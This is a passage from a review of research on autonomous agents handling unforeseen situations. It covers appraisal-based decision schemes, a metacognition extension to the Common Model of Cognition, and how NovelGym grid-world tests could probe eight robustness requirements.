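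| R3. Many objectives | Novelty and the effect on goals direct attention among priorities | The goals include the safety of other people |
| R4. Partial observability | Novelty and the effect on goals help to separate uncertain outcomes from unknown situations | Some trace of what is hidden reaches the sensors |
| R5. Open world | The agent can choose to reflect, and so update its policies and features | It can build features its designers left out |
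| R6. Any timescale | Novelty, urgency and the effect on goals indicate how to decide at this moment | Appraisal takes less time than the danger allows |
| R7. Perseverance | Appraisals guide the response in the context of the agent's task | The agent can tell an accident from a deliberate limit |
| R8. Efficient improvement | Metareasoning starts a review afterwards | The agent has kept the records the review needs |

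These conditions are hard to meet. In the Tempe crash, the object's changing labels could have produced a high novelty score. But the software had lost track of the woman's movement, so an urgency score based on its predictions would have stayed low. Appraisal is limited by the features and sensors it uses. If lava looks like rock to a forklift's sensors, the forklift would classify the situation as familiar.

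Wray and colleagues present the scheme as a hypothesis, without an implementation. They leave open whether fixed processes or the agent's knowledge should generate the appraisals, and whether appraisal should run separately from other reasoning or take turns with it. In their scheme, the agent must also learn the mapping from appraisals to ways of deciding. Six appraisals with three levels each give 729 combinations, and the agent can't safely learn the most dangerous ones by trial and error. It would have to learn the mapping largely from simulation or from other domains, which is why they call transfer between domains a key test.

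### Earlier programs that use appraisal

Most earlier programs that compute appraisals were models of human psychology or simulations of emotional behaviour, so they offer little evidence about safety. Appraisal has also guided a simulated robot exploring 784 floor plans. The robot's software predicted the result of each candidate action and judged it for progress, new information and collisions. When the robot stopped finding anything new, it went back along its path and tried elsewhere.

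The robot left 331 of the plans partly unexplored, compared with 484 for an earlier version that used one fixed strategy. The earlier version collided with something in 18 plans, and the new one in none. Changing strategy in response to appraisals can therefore get a robot out of a dead end. But the designers had defined every quantity that the robot judged, and the floor plans, which contained walls and doorways, included nothing outside its design scope.

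The robot was also slow, taking about 1.7 seconds per decision and up to 5.3 seconds when a decision involved two changes of strategy. If the sliding forklift took that long to judge its situation urgent, it would probably hit someone first. Much of the delay came from predicting the results of actions, so an appraisal for emergencies would have to use signals that are faster to compute.

A companion paper, *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025), describes how an agent's architecture could support this kind of reasoning. The Common Model is a general outline of the parts of a human-like mind, such as perception, working memory and long-term memory. Under the proposal, each part would report on its own state, for instance that a perception was unexpected or that a memory search failed. Such a report can prompt the agent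 to reason about its own thinking until it has dealt with the cause.

One of their examples addresses R8. A robot has put leftovers in a refrigerator, closing and reopening the door for each item. When its instructor says it should improve, it recalls what it did, notices the repetition and learns to leave the door open until it has finished. It needs only one episode to learn this, but the instructor has to tell it that something was wrong.

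Laird and colleagues' design uses the same machinery for ordinary reasoning and for reasoning about reasoning (metareasoning), so the two have to share time. They acknowledge that an urgent task can prevent an agent from examining its own thinking. Such an agent would therefore still need a quick response that works without metareasoning. Their proposal is a framework, without experimental results.

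### Do people meet the requirements?

Wray and colleagues argue for appraisal partly by claiming that human behaviour generally meets the requirements. Adults do cope with many new situations. The motorists who turned round and drove away from the tsunami, for example, had no plan for one. But the claim is broad, and Wray and colleagues give no success rate.

It is also unclear how much of people's success comes from appraisal. Wray and colleagues accept that knowledge and skills built up over a lifetime explain some of it. A two-year-old can be surprised, frightened and drawn to new things, but she can't safely cross a busy road alone because she lacks the knowledge to turn these appraisals into safe actions. A new agent may lack that knowledge too.

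Stories of resilience may also mislead, because people who respond badly to a deadly situation often don't survive to describe it. Quick reactions can make things worse, as when a driver on ice brakes hard and loses the ability to steer. And people can't appraise a danger they haven't seen, and they don't reliably notice that they need to react. The operator in Tempe, for example, was looking down.

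The Tempe case was a failure of attention, not a poor response to something unfamiliar, so it doesn't refute the premise. A fair test would have to compare how people respond to the same event when they expect it and when they don't, and separate practised skill from general judgement. Even if people turned out to do badly, appraisal could still be useful to a machine. An engineer can test this by building an agent with and without appraisal and giving both versions the same unfamiliar situations.

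### Testing for situations that nobody foresaw

Testers have to invent the situations that an agent wasn't designed for, so those situations aren't wholly unforeseen. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) makes this problem more manageable by defining novelty relative to the agent. Something is novel if the agent hasn't experienced it and can't derive it from what it knows. The tester can know all about the event, provided that the agent and its developers don't.

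NovelGym is software for building and changing small grid worlds like the one in the RAPid-Learn experiments, where an agent collects materials to make a pogo stick. Testers can change the layout, objects, recipes, available actions, and the effects or costs of actions, separately or in combination. The 12 changes that Goel and colleagues built would give 66 pairs and 220 sets of three if all were compatible.

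Goel and colleagues trained four agents in the unchanged world and tested them on five of the changes, four of which were harmful. In one harmful change, the crafting table catches fire, and the agent has to fetch a bucket of water before it can use the table. Adapting to the harmful changes took between about 66,000 and 854,000 steps on average, and none of the agents came near meeting R8. Goel and colleagues note that a real robot would rarely have the opportunity for so much practice.

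The fifth change added a chest containing everything the agent needed. The two agents that combined planning with learning ignored it because they started to learn only when an action failed. They still completed the task, so counting only successes would not have shown that they overlooked a much easier way to do it.

NovelGym makes one part of the problem easier than it is in reality, because the software can automatically extend what the agent observes and does when a new object appears. An agent that has never encountered an axe then receives a signal for axes, whereas a real forklift doesn't gain an oil sensor when it encounters oil. To test for missing features and senses, testers should leave the agent's inputs unchanged.

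Testing R6 requires events that are equally strange but leave the agent different amounts of time to respond. The burning table could be destroyed after 10 steps in one version and after 1,000 in another. An agent that responded identically in both would fail, however well it recognised the fire. NovelGym can already schedule delayed events, such as a sapling that appears three steps after the agent breaks a tree, so adding these versions should be a modest extension.

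A test of all the requirements together could build on the same fire:

- The agent gets one life and a limited supply of materials that it can't recover (R1 and R2).
- A wall hides the fire until the agent is close (R4), and the fire destroys the table after a period that varies between tests (R6).
- The agent must still make the pogo stick on its first attempt, while keeping a second promise, such as a delivery to a trader (R3 and R7).
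- The fire returns later in a different place, and the agent should handle it better (R8). Eventually fires stop, and the agent should stop carrying the bucket everywhere (R5).

Testers should score each run on all eight requirements together. Otherwise, an agent could pass each requirement separately without ever meeting them all at once, for example by doing nothing to survive one test and walking through the fire to finish the task in another. Testers should also add a bystander, because none of the eight requirements specifically covers a bystander's safety.

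An independent team could stop developers from training agents on the test by keeping its changes secret, as the evaluators of the Monopoly agents did, and discarding them after use. It could also withhold one kind of change entirely. Developers might train agents on new layouts, objects, recipes, actions and costs, and the team could then test them in a world where familiar actions have different effects. If an agent's survival rate fell from 99 per cent on the practised kinds of change to 80 per cent on the withheld kind, the lower figure would be a better guide to how it might perform in the open world. Even that figure could be too high, because the open world may contain kinds of change that the testers did not think of.
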